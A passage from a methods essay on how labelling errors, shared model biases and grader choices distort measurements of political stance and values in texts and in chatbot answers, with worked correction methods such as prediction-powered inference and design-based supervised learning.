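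The study's results on change over time are even less vulnerable to a constant bias. MSNBC's average score moved 11.8 points to the left, from 46.1 in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020. If GPT-4o placed everything six points too far to the right in both periods, the shift would still be 11.8 points. The claim that Fox is further from neutral than MSNBC is more vulnerable to such a bias, because it depends on where neutral falls on the scale. The three broadcast networks had median scores very close to 50, which suggests that 50 is neutral if their news is neutral, but GPT-4o might instead have learned to treat mainstream network news as neutral.

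The models might also have recognised the stations and relied on their reputations, since transcripts can contain the names of hosts and programmes. Dutta and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing segments from before and after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human coders' at 0.92 for the earlier segments and 0.94 for the later ones. This shows that the model wasn't just relying on memorised broadcasts, but Fox's reputation was in its training data whichever segments it scored. Removing names from the transcripts would be a more direct test.

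### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Comparing several models can detect a bias that only some of them have. It can't detect one that they all share. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the correct score, a bias common to all models and an error of its own. The difference between two models' scores is then

(correct score + shared bias + error A) − (correct score + shared bias + error B) = error A − error B

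Models that share a bias can agree closely however large the bias is, because it cancels out when their scores are compared. Averaging the scores doesn't remove it. If each model's own errors are independent and typically about 8 points, averaging 16 models reduces those errors to about 2 points, but a shared bias of 5 points stays at 5. The close agreement therefore makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

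Shared biases are likely because companies train their models on many of the same texts and by similar methods. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six coding tasks with four kinds of prompt. Some of the models avoided labels for harmful content and others used them too often, so comparing the models would have exposed these errors. But when coding political stance, all three softened strong judgements towards neutral. A majority vote among the models would preserve that error. The error would also affect parties unequally, because softening would distort the results more for parties that make many strong statements.

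Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, illustrates that agreement between models can be weak evidence of accuracy. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, used their general knowledge to score the power of the state in 12 countries over time. They agreed fairly well on changes between decades (alpha = 0.68). Yet for most countries, Claude's scores were almost unrelated to changes in an index based on experts' judgements. For instance, the models described Iran in the 1880s as a weak state, but it was near the top of the index.

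Songhori's explanation is that the index measures only control over territory, while the models scored the state's power more broadly. This is plausible, but the models' agreement is not evidence for it, because they would also agree if they had all learned the same mistaken account of Iranian history. Songhori therefore treats agreement between models as a sign of reliability, not accuracy.

Human labels are an independent check on a model's bias only if the labelers don't share it. In the television study, GPT-4o agreed with three trained research assistants about as closely as they agreed with one another. But Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the assistants might also have had a liberal bias, in which case the high agreement would be weak evidence that the labels were neutral.

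An experiment that assigns party names to statements at random avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require correct labels. The wording is identical in every version, so any consistent difference must come from the name. All four models in the Austrian experiment labelled statements more favourably when they carried the Greens' name and less favourably when they carried the Freedom Party's. If the researchers had only compared the models' labels for named statements with one another, they could have mistaken this shared effect for accurate coding.

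This method only detects bias caused by names. To look for bias in how a model reads the content, researchers could write matched statements that differ in political direction, such as "Taxes on the rich are far too low" and "Taxes on the rich are far too high". A model that scores the first as moderately left-wing and the second as extremely right-wing may be treating the two sides differently. But someone has to decide whether the statements are equally extreme, and people on the left and right may disagree.

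## How do labelling errors distort measured priorities, and can they be corrected?

Researchers studying priorities usually calculate what share of each party's sentences carries each label, then compare the shares. Even when missed appeals and false labels cancel out in the total, a comparison between two groups of texts can be badly wrong.

### Why differences shrink

Yeste and Rosso give the example of a value that appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. The coder finds half of the sentences that express the value and wrongly marks 5% of those that don't.

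| Share of all sentences | Manifestos | News |
|---|---|---|
| Express the value | 14% | 6% |
| Correctly marked | 7% | 3% |
| Wrongly marked | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Marked in total | 11.3% | 7.7% |

The real difference is 8 percentage points, but the measured difference is only 3.6. This error is easy to miss because the average of the two measured shares is 9.5%, close to the true 10%, and the coder labels about nine sentences in ten correctly.

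The size of the loss follows from two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sentences with the value that the coder marks, here 0.50. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sentences without it that the coder marks anyway, here 0.05. If p is the value's prevalence, the measured share is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

When the rates are the same in both groups, the first FPR drops out as we subtract one group's share from the other's:

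measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

In the example, this gives 0.45 × 8 = 3.6. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. It happens because the group that uses the value more has more appeals for the coder to miss, while the other group has more sentences without the value that the coder can wrongly label as containing it. With these rates, misses and false labels cancel out at a prevalence of about 9%, so the measured share is too low for groups above that point and too high for groups below it.

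Coding more text doesn't help. Ten times as many documents would only give a more precise estimate of 3.6 points.

### When the error rates differ

Errors can also create differences between parties where none exist. Suppose a value appears in 10% of each party's sentences, and a model finds half of those sentences for both parties. If it wrongly marks 5% of the first party's other sentences and 10% of the second's, the measured shares are 9.5% and 14%. Party names in the text are one possible cause of such a gap in error rates, as the Austrian experiment showed.

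The same can happen over time. If a researcher switches between two elections to a better model that misses fewer mentions of a value, that value may seem to have become more common even though parties mention it as often as before.

Error rates that differ between sources can also hide attenuation or reverse a difference. In the manifesto and news example, suppose the coder wrongly assigns the value to 10% of the manifesto sentences that lack it, rather than 5%. The measured share for manifestos rises to 15.6%, and the difference from news becomes 7.9 points, which is almost exactly right. If the coder makes the extra errors on news sentences instead, the measured share for news rises to 12.4%, above the 11.3% for manifestos, and news seems to stress the value more.

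Ranking values within a single text has a similar problem, because models find some values much more easily than others. Suppose a manifesto appeals to each of two values in 5% of its sentences. A model finds 60% of the appeals to the first value and 20% of the appeals to the second, and for each value it also wrongly marks 1% of the sentences that don't appeal to it. It will put their shares at about 4% and 2%, so the first value will look twice as important.

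### The threshold decides the count

A classifier gives each sentence a probability of expressing a value, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or no. Yeste and Rosso tested how the choice of threshold affects counts by comparing their main system's counts with the expert labels for 14,569 test sentences. The system averages three DeBERTa classifiers trained on the English version of ValuesML and does about as well as the best ValueEval'24 systems that used the translations.

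| Way of counting | Total value mentions, compared with experts | A 10-point difference between manifestos and news becomes | A 10-point difference between languages becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 39% too few | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Threshold with the best macro-F1 | 28% too many | 11.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Thresholds matched to prevalence | 1% too many | 9.6 points | 5.8 points |
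| Average of calibrated probabilities | Correct | 6.6 points | 3.7 points |

The default threshold of 0.5 misses many appeals because the classifier rarely gives a rare value a probability that high. Tuning the threshold for macro-F1, as competition entrants usually do, has the opposite effect and marks too many sentences. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the number of sentences the model marks and the number that have the reference label. Marking one more sentence adds 1 to the denominator and, if the sentence has a probability q of being a hit, adds 2q to the numerator on average. The score therefore rises whenever q is more than half the current F1. For a value with an F1 of 0.34, marking any sentence with a probability above 0.17 raises the score, although about five in six of the new labels at that level will be wrong.

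Some of the extra labels may not be errors. In ValuesML, curators kept only the dominant values in each sentence, so a model's label for a secondary value counts as a false positive even if the value is present.

Prevalence-matched thresholds avoid the overcount. For each value, the researcher takes a hand-coded sample and chooses the threshold at which the classifier marks the value in as many sentences as the experts did. Macro-F1, the score that benchmarks use to rank systems, is almost the same with these thresholds as with the tuned threshold (0.336 and 0.335), so it doesn't reveal that the tuned threshold overcounts by more than a quarter.

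This method works only if the new texts resemble the sample. When Yeste and Rosso applied the thresholds to individual languages, the totals were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. For the whole corpus, reusing the experts' shares from the sample was nearly as accurate as using the classifier, with an average error per value of 0.27 percentage points compared with 0.21.

For the last row of the table, Yeste and Rosso used no threshold. They adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of sentences with a probability of 0.3 express the value, then averaged the probabilities. The total is correct, but differences between groups shrink more than with any of the thresholds. Of the 13 differences between manifestos and news that were significant with these averages, five were not significant in the expert labels. The usual confidence intervals account only for chance in which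 documents are sampled. If classification errors push a difference in one direction, the interval narrows around the wrong number as the sample grows, which is one way to reach the false conclusions that Baumann and colleagues counted.

### Counts from a prompted model

A prompted model that answers yes or no has no visible threshold, but the prompt and training can change how much evidence it needs before it answers yes. Yeste and Rosso tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024. With coded examples in the prompt, it marked 86% more value mentions than the experts. When a separate step first decided whether a sentence expressed any value, the excess fell to 61%. After further training on the corpus, the model marked 54% fewer than the experts.

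Gemma also got one comparison backwards. The experts found stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. Gemma, with the extra step, found it in 1.7% and 4.9%. Equal error rates in both kinds of text would have shrunk the difference but not reversed it, unless Gemma marked the value more often where it was absent than where it was present, so its error rates almost certainly differed between the two. The classifier got the direction right at every threshold, although the threshold tuned for macro-F1 inflated the difference from 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points.

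Each of Gemma's results comes from a single run, and Yeste and Rosso didn't test the counts of any larger model. A current frontier model may do much better, but researchers should still check whether its counts match experts' counts in each group, however well it scores on single sentences.

### Undoing the errors

If a hand-coded sample shows how often a coder errs, it should be possible to work backwards from the measured share to the true one. The oldest method, the adjusted count, does this by rearranging the formula above:

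p = (measured share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the first version of the example, this gives (11.3 − 5) ÷ 0.45 = 14% for manifestos and (7.7 − 5) ÷ 0.45 = 6% for news, which are the true shares.

The method depends on the error rates being the same in every group. In the version where the coder wrongly marks 10% of manifesto sentences, a researcher who measured the error rates only on news would adjust the manifesto share from 15.6% to (15.6 − 5) ÷ 0.45 = 23.6%. The measured difference between manifestos and news was 7.9 points, which was nearly right by luck, but the correction raises it to 17.6 points.

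Something very similar happened with ValuesML. For universalism–concern, the value of equality and justice for everyone, the classifier wrongly marked 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it but only 2.8% of such news sentences. It also found 55% of the real appeals in manifestos but only 41% of those in news. Manifestos and news differed by 10.2 points in the experts' labels, but by 30.4 points in the adjusted counts. Across all 19 values, versions of the method inflated the differences by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. Measuring the error rates separately in each group removed this bias, but the rates were then so imprecise that the method detected none of the nine significant differences.

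Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the two error rates. The researcher has experts hand-code a random sample from each group, subtracts the model's share in that sample from the experts' share, and adds the difference to the model's share for the whole group.

Suppose the manifestos contain 20,000 sentences and the model marks 15.6% of them as appeals. Experts code a random 1,000 of the 20,000 and find 150 appeals, by chance 10 more than expected. The model marks 160 in the same sample, so its share is one point too high, and the corrected estimate for all manifestos is 15.6 − 1.0 = 14.6%. This is closer to the true 14% than the 15% from the experts' sample alone. In a sample of 1,000 news sentences, experts find 60 appeals and the model marks 77, so the corrected share is 7.7 − 1.7 = 6%. The estimated difference between manifestos and news is 8.6 points, compared with 17.6 from the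 adjusted count.

The correction is reliable only if the sample represents the group. A sample of 1,000 sentences from five manifestos provides much less information than 1,000 sentences from 200 manifestos, because sentences in the same document tend to express the same values.

Yeste and Rosso tried this on all 684 comparisons, one for each value and pair of languages. In the expert labels, 126 of these comparisons were significant. The table shows how many of those 126 each method detected and its average error over all 684.

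| Method | Significant differences detected | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence-matched counts | 49% | 1.29 points |
| Experts' shares in the hand-coded sample alone | 74% | 1.34 points |
| Calibrated averages, corrected with each language's own sample | 86% | 0.94 points |

Each language had about 58 hand-coded documents. With about 22, the correction still beat plain counts on the significant differences, but by much less, and with about 6 it did worse than plain counts. A researcher with so few documents can instead measure how much differences shrink on average and divide the measured differences by that factor. On ValuesML, a 10-point difference between languages typically appeared as 5.8 points before this adjustment and 9.0 after it. The adjustment also magnified the random error in small differences, so the average error rose to 1.54 points.

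### Correcting a regression

Many studies go beyond comparing two shares. They ask, for instance, whether right-wing parties appeal more to security once one takes account of country and year. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for such questions. It gives every sentence a corrected value that the researcher then uses in the regression in place of the label. For a sentence that nobody has hand-coded, the corrected value is the model's prediction. For a hand-coded one, it is

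prediction + (expert label − prediction) ÷ probability of being hand-coded

In the example, experts code 1,000 of the 20,000 manifesto sentences, so each sentence has a 5% chance of being coded. Suppose the prediction is 0.3 for each of 100 sentences, but experts would find the value in only 20 of them. On average, experts code five of the 100 and find the value in one. That sentence gets a corrected value of 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14.3, and the other four get 0.3 − 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = −5.7 each. These numbers make no sense as labels because each hand-coded sentence also corrects for 19 that experts didn't code. But all 100 corrected values add up to 95 × 0.3 + 14.3 − 4 × 5.7 = 20, which is the right total.

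This is the same calculation as prediction-powered inference when the goal is to estimate a simple share from a plain random sample, with the model's own labels as the predictions. The more general form also allows uneven sampling, so a researcher can have experts code a larger proportion of the sentences that seem to express a rare value, as long as every sentence has a known chance of selection above zero. If that condition isn't met, the method offers no guarantee. A researcher who hand-coded whichever texts were convenient doesn't know these chances, and hand-coded manifestos from 2020 can't be used to correct a model's labels for 2024 because the 2024 texts had no chance of being selected.

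Egami and colleagues show why the correction can still be needed when accuracy is high. In one simulation, the automatic labels were 90% accurate, yet the regression's 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In another test, GPT-3 was 90% accurate at identifying US Congress bills about the economy. But only 10% of the bills were about the economy, so a program that never chose that label would also have been 90% accurate.

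They also estimated how common various labels were in collections of about 500 texts, using 100 hand labels and flan-ul2, an early open model. The table gives the typical error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model labels alone | Hand labels alone | Both, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
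| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Types of hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

On three of the four tasks, 100 hand labels were far better than 500 labels from the model. The correction protected the estimate from a poor model's errors, but the toxicity results show that such a model's labels improve the estimate only a little, while a more accurate model's labels improve it more. On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time. Without hand labels, a researcher couldn't tell whether a task was like emotion or like toxicity.

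### When the hand labels are wrong

All these methods treat the hand labels as correct, so they replace the model's errors with those of the human coders. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured the consequences by estimating how much less likely logged-in editors were to write a personal attack in about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Labels from a separate panel of crowd workers gave a regression coefficient of −1.42, which served as the reference answer. Labels from a simple word-based classifier gave about −1.03. Correcting them with the majority label of two other coders gave about −1.09, which removed only a seventh of the error.

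Majority votes help little when coders make the same mistakes, for example by missing a subtle insult.

Chew and Williams propose a two-stage correction. An expert rechecks a random sample of the hand-coded texts to correct the human labels, and the corrected human labels are then used to correct the model's. On the Wikipedia comments, this gave −1.41. The expert should recheck more of the texts on which the coders disagreed, but must also recheck some on which they agreed, to detect mistakes the coders share.

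The second stage makes the result depend on the expert's judgement. It can recover only the labels that this expert would have given to every text, so if the expert systematically misreads one party, the estimate will have the same bias.

None of these methods can correct a bad codebook. Suppose a codebook defines security so that it covers crime and war but not secure jobs or pensions. Left-wing parties that promise "security in old age" will seem to give security low priority. Experts who follow the codebook will agree with one another, the correction will bring the model's counts into line with theirs, and the confidence intervals will narrow around a figure that doesn't measure what the researcher meant by security.

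The result for ValuesML languages has a similar weakness, because each language team seems to have had its own standard for marking a value. A correction based on the Hebrew team's documents makes the model count as that team would, so some of the 86% of differences that it detected may be differences between teams. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge this and checked part of the problem by comparing each value's share of all value mentions instead of its share of sentences. This removes the effect of a team that marks more of every value, and the methods performed much the same. It doesn't remove the effect of a team that prefers one value to another, for example by choosing societal security where others would choose conformity to rules. The comparison between manifestos and news is safer, because the same teams coded both.

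### Texts with no single right label

Corrections also need each text to have a correct label that an expert could in principle supply. Nakamura and colleagues propose a different approach for texts on which the codebook leaves more than one label defensible. Instead of choosing a label, the researcher calculates the result twice, once with every ambiguous text counted as lacking the value and once with every ambiguous text counted as having it. The true share lies somewhere between:

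lowest share = clear appeals ÷ all texts

highest share = (clear appeals + ambiguous texts) ÷ all texts

Suppose a manifesto of 1,000 sentences has 100 clear appeals to security and 50 ambiguous ones. Security's share of the manifesto is then between 10% and 15%. If a rival's manifesto of the same length has 60 clear appeals and 20 ambiguous ones, its share is between 6% and 8%, so the first party stresses security more however one reads the ambiguous sentences. If the rival instead has 90 ambiguous sentences, its range is 6% to 15%, and one can't tell from the labels which party stresses security more.

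People judge only a random sample of texts for ambiguity. Several models label every text, and disagreement between them serves as a first guess at which other texts are ambiguous. The researcher then uses the sample to correct this guess, just as design-based supervised learning corrects labels. The method still requires correct labels for the unambiguous texts, or a sample good enough to correct those labels. If reviewers overlook ambiguity, the range will be too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible.

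They applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The study argued that the permanent members of the Security Council benefit from doing so, because it moves the subject into a body they control, while small island states may resist it for the same reason. After writing a detailed codebook, the three researchers reviewed 200 randomly chosen passages and judged 24 of them ambiguous. One listed climate change, refugees and war as challenges that need urgent action, which could mean that the speaker considers climate change a security threat or is only mentioning it next to one. The estimated effect can change sign depending on how such passages are labelled. Design-based supervised learning gave a much more precise estimate on the same data because it gave every passage a single label.

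If 12% of the speeches in each of two groups are ambiguous, the difference between the groups can move by up to 12 points in either direction, depending on how those speeches are labelled.

But the difference reaches the ends of its range only if a researcher resolves the ambiguous texts in one direction for one group and in the opposite direction for the other. In the example with 50 ambiguous sentences in one manifesto and 20 in the other, the full range is 2 to 9 points. A researcher who applied the same rule to both parties would get 7 points by counting all the ambiguous sentences, or 4 by counting none. A change of sign within the range therefore shows that the labels don't settle the question, but it doesn't show that any sensible codebook would reverse the answer. Where there is a good reason to prefer one rule, adding it to the codebook will usually achieve more than reporting a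 wide range.

### Does frequency show priority?

Even a perfectly measured share shows only how often a text appeals to a value. The evidence is mixed on whether that frequency reflects the value's importance to the party or author. In Benoit and Laver's comparison, shares of hand-coded sentences only moderately matched experts' ratings of how important issues were to parties.

The most direct evidence on values comes from Lake, Sneddon and Karl's companion study to ValuesML, published in *Political Psychology*. In the texts that the 66 experts coded, security and power were the most prominent values, and tradition and hedonism the least. This pattern was highly consistent across the nine languages. But it matched neither the values that people ranked as most important to themselves in nationally representative surveys of 156,623 people nor the values associated with being politically active.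 Humans assigned all the labels, so model errors can't have caused the mismatch.

Surveys and political texts may show different priorities because the surveys ask people about their own lives, while the texts are mostly about what governments should do. Someone may care most about family and friends and still want parties to talk about crime and the economy, because families need government more for policing than for looking after each other. This is one of at least two explanations simpler than politicians and journalists being out of touch with the public.

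The choice of texts also favoured some values over others. Scharfbillig and colleagues report that the project picked manifesto excerpts on a short list of policy areas, such as energy, immigration, defence and the minimum wage. Excerpts on defence or the economy made up 37% of the total, and news articles on the same two subjects made up 31%. Those subjects tend to bring up security and control over resources, which counts as a form of power. The list for manifestos left out religion, family life and leisure, which would be expected to bring up tradition and pleasure. All nine language teams worked from similar lists, so the selection may partly explain the consistency across languages. Lake and colleagues show that the values in these texts differ from the public's, but ranking the values in political writing as a whole would require a random sample of it.

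How often a text mentions a value can also be a misleading measure of its priority. A party may rarely mention democracy because nobody in the country opposes it, then mention it constantly when democracy comes under threat, even if the party's commitment hasn't changed. This is one reason to record, as the ValuesML coders did, whether a text presents a value as attained or constrained. If most of a newspaper's references to security describe burglaries and attacks, the count reflects events more than the paper's priorities.

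Two parties may also use the same word for different goals. Kraft and Klemmensen found in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* that liberal and conservative politicians attach different meanings to the same moral terms. If both parties mention fairness in 5% of their sentences, but one means that everyone should have enough and the other that people should keep what they earn, the equal percentages would hide the disagreement.

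The share of sentences about a value is still a good measure of attention, and many questions in political science are about attention. But finding out which value a party would put first requires passages in which values conflict. "We will not give up our freedoms for the sake of security" mentions each value once, so a count treats them as equal, although the speaker puts freedom above security. A codebook could include instructions to mark such passages and record which value prevails. They may be rare, and researchers would have to show that models can code them, but a few dozen could be more informative about a party's priorities than thousands of sentences that each praise a single value.

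## What does this imply for measuring the values of AI systems?

People ask chatbots about abortion, careers and family quarrels, and the companies that build them want to know which values and political leanings the chatbots' answers express. There are far too many answers for people to read, so developers often have a second language model, called a grader, label or score them. This is also coding, with the grader's instructions as the codebook, and the labels can be unreliable or invalid for the same reasons as labels for manifestos.

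### Values in everyday conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude expresses in ordinary use. It began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed those mainly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read these and listed the values the chatbot expressed in each.

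The grader identified any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide a response, and named each one in one to four words instead of choosing from a fixed list. This produced 3,307 different labels, which the researchers grouped into five broad categories. The most common labels were helpfulness and professionalism (each in about 23% of conversations), followed by transparency (17%).

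Many of these would not count as values in Schwartz's theory. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals and rejects some theorists' view that ways of behaving also count. Thoroughness, another of the most common labels, is a way of behaving. Researchers describing how a chatbot works can reasonably count it, but the resulting percentages can't be compared with those for people or manifestos. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need their own framework.

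The counts also depend on how much evidence the prompt requires. In one public example, a chatbot shortened the title of an online listing for artificial desserts at a user's request. With one prompt, the grader recorded four values: helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. With another, which asked only for values that the chatbot had stated outright, the grader recorded none. The main results use the first prompt, with which the grader recorded an average of four values per conversation and no values in only 1.4% of conversations.

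Six people checked the grader's lists of values for 80 conversations and approved 79 of them (98.8%). But they saw the grader's labels and reasoning before judging whether the labels covered the values they would have named themselves. This is much easier than coding a conversation independently. Either expert's label for the school bus sentence would probably have passed such a check, although the two experts disagreed. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well the six reviewers agreed with one another, which they list as a limitation.

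A check of 80 conversations also provides almost no evidence about rare labels. Three quarters of the 3,307 labels each occur less than 0.04% of the time, so the reviewers were unlikely to see any particular one of them.

### Two tests of political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version is a complaint about an invasion.

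GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Its instructions covered five faults: dismissing the user's political views, amplifying them, presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

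OpenAI wrote reference answers meant to show the right standard of objectivity, and used them to check the grader while refining the grader's instructions. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with people. Even the reference answers didn't score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing what the reference answers scored.

OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 200 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of the political ones were biased. The grader can't have wrongly flagged many responses, since that would have pushed the total above 0.01%, but it could have missed many biased ones. If it caught only a tenth of them, the true rate could be ten times the estimate. Having people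 check 1,000 random responses wouldn't show how many it missed, because the sample might well contain no biased ones. Researchers would need to sample political responses more heavily, at known rates, as they can when using hand-coded samples to correct labels.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model had refused. On the first criterion, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

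The comparison was not quite equal because the Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

### Agreement between graders

Anthropic tested its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly against other models. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on even-handedness for 94% of pairs, and with GPT-5 for 92%. People in a similar evaluation agreed with one another only 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that models are much more consistent. These figures measure reliability. To tell whether the grader's verdicts were valid, we would need to know how often they matched careful human judgements, which Anthropic doesn't report.

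Raw agreement also overstates reliability when most pairs get the same verdict, as it does for rare labels. If two graders each called 90% of the pairs even-handed, 92% agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.56.

The next table shows how closely the scores that different graders gave to the tested models were correlated.

| Criterion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
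|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On every criterion, the two Claude models agreed more closely with each other than Sonnet did with GPT-5. Shared leanings among models from one company could explain this, but there are other possible reasons. With only six models to compare, one unusual score can change a correlation a lot. The method of grading may also matter, because the Claude verdicts came from the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, while GPT-5's came from the answer it wrote.

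Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* examines the largest disagreement between the graders, Claude and GPT-5, on even-handedness, which concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked, or in which one side got noticeably stronger arguments. Claude marked such pairs down. Both graders had the same instructions, so the codebook probably has a gap. Until someone decides whether an empty but polite answer counts as equal treatment, Llama 4's score will depend partly on the choice of grader.

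### Does a grader favour answers like its own?

A model that grades its own answers may repeat the misjudgements it made when writing them. Some Americans hear "undocumented immigrants" as the neutral term, and others hear it as a liberal one. A model that has learned to treat the term as neutral will use it when answering and won't mark it as slanted when grading. Models from different companies can share this misjudgement, and their agreement then hides it, as it does when models code political texts.

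Training can create a closer link between a grader and the models it grades. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit certain traits, including discussing politics in a balanced way without taking sides. A Claude grader has therefore learned a particular idea of a fair answer, and the Claude models it grades have learned to produce such answers. If that idea is right, the grader is well qualified, but if it is one-sided, the grader will miss the bias in the answers. Huang and colleagues note that, in their own study, Claude's training to be helpful may predispose it to find helpfulness, or may help it recognise Claude's values more accurately.

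A grader might also simply prefer its own style. To test for this, researchers can have two models, A and B, grade both their own answers and each other's, then calculate

(A's score for A − A's score for B) − (B's score for A − B's score for B)

Suppose A gives its own answers 90 and B's answers 80, while B gives A's answers 84 and its own 86. A's answers score 10 points higher than B's when A grades and 2 points lower when B grades, so the result is 10 − (−2) = 12 points. The subtraction removes any general difference in strictness, and it removes any real difference in quality because both graders see the same answers. The remaining 12 points are the two graders' combined tendency to favour themselves. This total doesn't show which grader is responsible, and it could also arise because each grader stresses the part of the instructions that its own answers satisfy. Human scores for the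 same answers would help to separate these explanations.

Neither developer reports this calculation. Self-preference is a greater concern in OpenAI's evaluation, because GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers alongside those of older models, and the GPT-5 models came out best. Their lead may be real, but it would be more convincing if a grader from another company also found it. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude did not rank its own family first for even-handedness, and the graders' largest disagreement was over a model from neither company. This is evidence against a very strong self-preference, but a moderate one could still explain some of the small gaps between the leading models.

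Hiding the model's name is only a partial safeguard. Huang and colleagues left Claude's name out of the prompts for finding values, but note that the assistant was often recognisable anyway. Researchers could measure the effect of names by attaching them to answers at random, as in the Austrian experiment with party names. They could also have a third model rewrite every answer in a uniform style before grading, although people would have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the values expressed.

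Readers' impressions offer a comparison that doesn't depend on a grader. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' discussions of contentious topics. The study came out before the GPT-5 models, and it measured how answers looked to readers, not whether they broke particular rules, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's low scores. But if readers from both parties see a slant in answers that a grader passes, the developer should find out whether the grader missed a violation or the rules don't cover that kind of slant.

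### Five models and a question about friends

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest warning about relying on agreement. The researchers gave 106 language models questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. To score the answers on Schwartz's ten basic values, they first had to decide which values each question measures. They settled this by a majority vote of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1.

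One question is about how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of the method working well and take the unanimity as a sign of high confidence.

Stimulation is the value of excitement and novelty, and conformity is the value of obeying rules and not upsetting others. Benevolence means protecting and improving the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, a description that fits friends. In Schwartz's own questionnaire, the item about being loyal to friends and devoted to close people measures benevolence. A table in Zhang and colleagues' own paper defines benevolence as concern for "the welfare of close others".

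Leaving out benevolence is much harder to justify than including stimulation or conformity. One could argue that friends make life exciting, or that keeping them takes some restraint. Choosing stimulation and conformity together is also odd, because they belong to opposing parts of Schwartz's circle.

The agreement was not a coincidence. If each model had picked two of the ten values at random, the chance of all five picking the same pair would have been about one in four million. But the models need not have used Schwartz's definitions to reach the same answer. They may have learned the same loose associations with friendship, or the prompt they all received may have steered them.

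The mistake affects the scores. On this question, a respondent who says that friends are "very important" gets the maximum of 1 towards both stimulation and conformity, and nothing towards benevolence. One question among 242 can't change the scores much on its own. But Zhang and colleagues rank stimulation first for nine of the twelve models they class as closed-source, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before concluding that these models value excitement, one would want to see which other questions count towards stimulation.

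Researchers could test the assignments without relying on any model's opinion by having the same respondents answer both the survey question and Schwartz's questionnaire. Their answers about friends should correlate more strongly with the value the question measures. Even then, one answer would be weak evidence of a person's values. Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer basic values from single opinions, because different values can lead to the same answer. Someone who names free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant of other people's views, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control.

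### What a system writes and what it would do

An expressed value is a property of a text, while a disposition is a tendency of the system that produced the text to favour certain outcomes across many situations, including untested ones. If a chatbot writes a prayer at a user's request, the text expresses religious devotion, but the chatbot may have no lasting tendency to promote religion. Huang and colleagues discuss this case, and they describe their results as patterns in responses without making claims about the model's inner properties.

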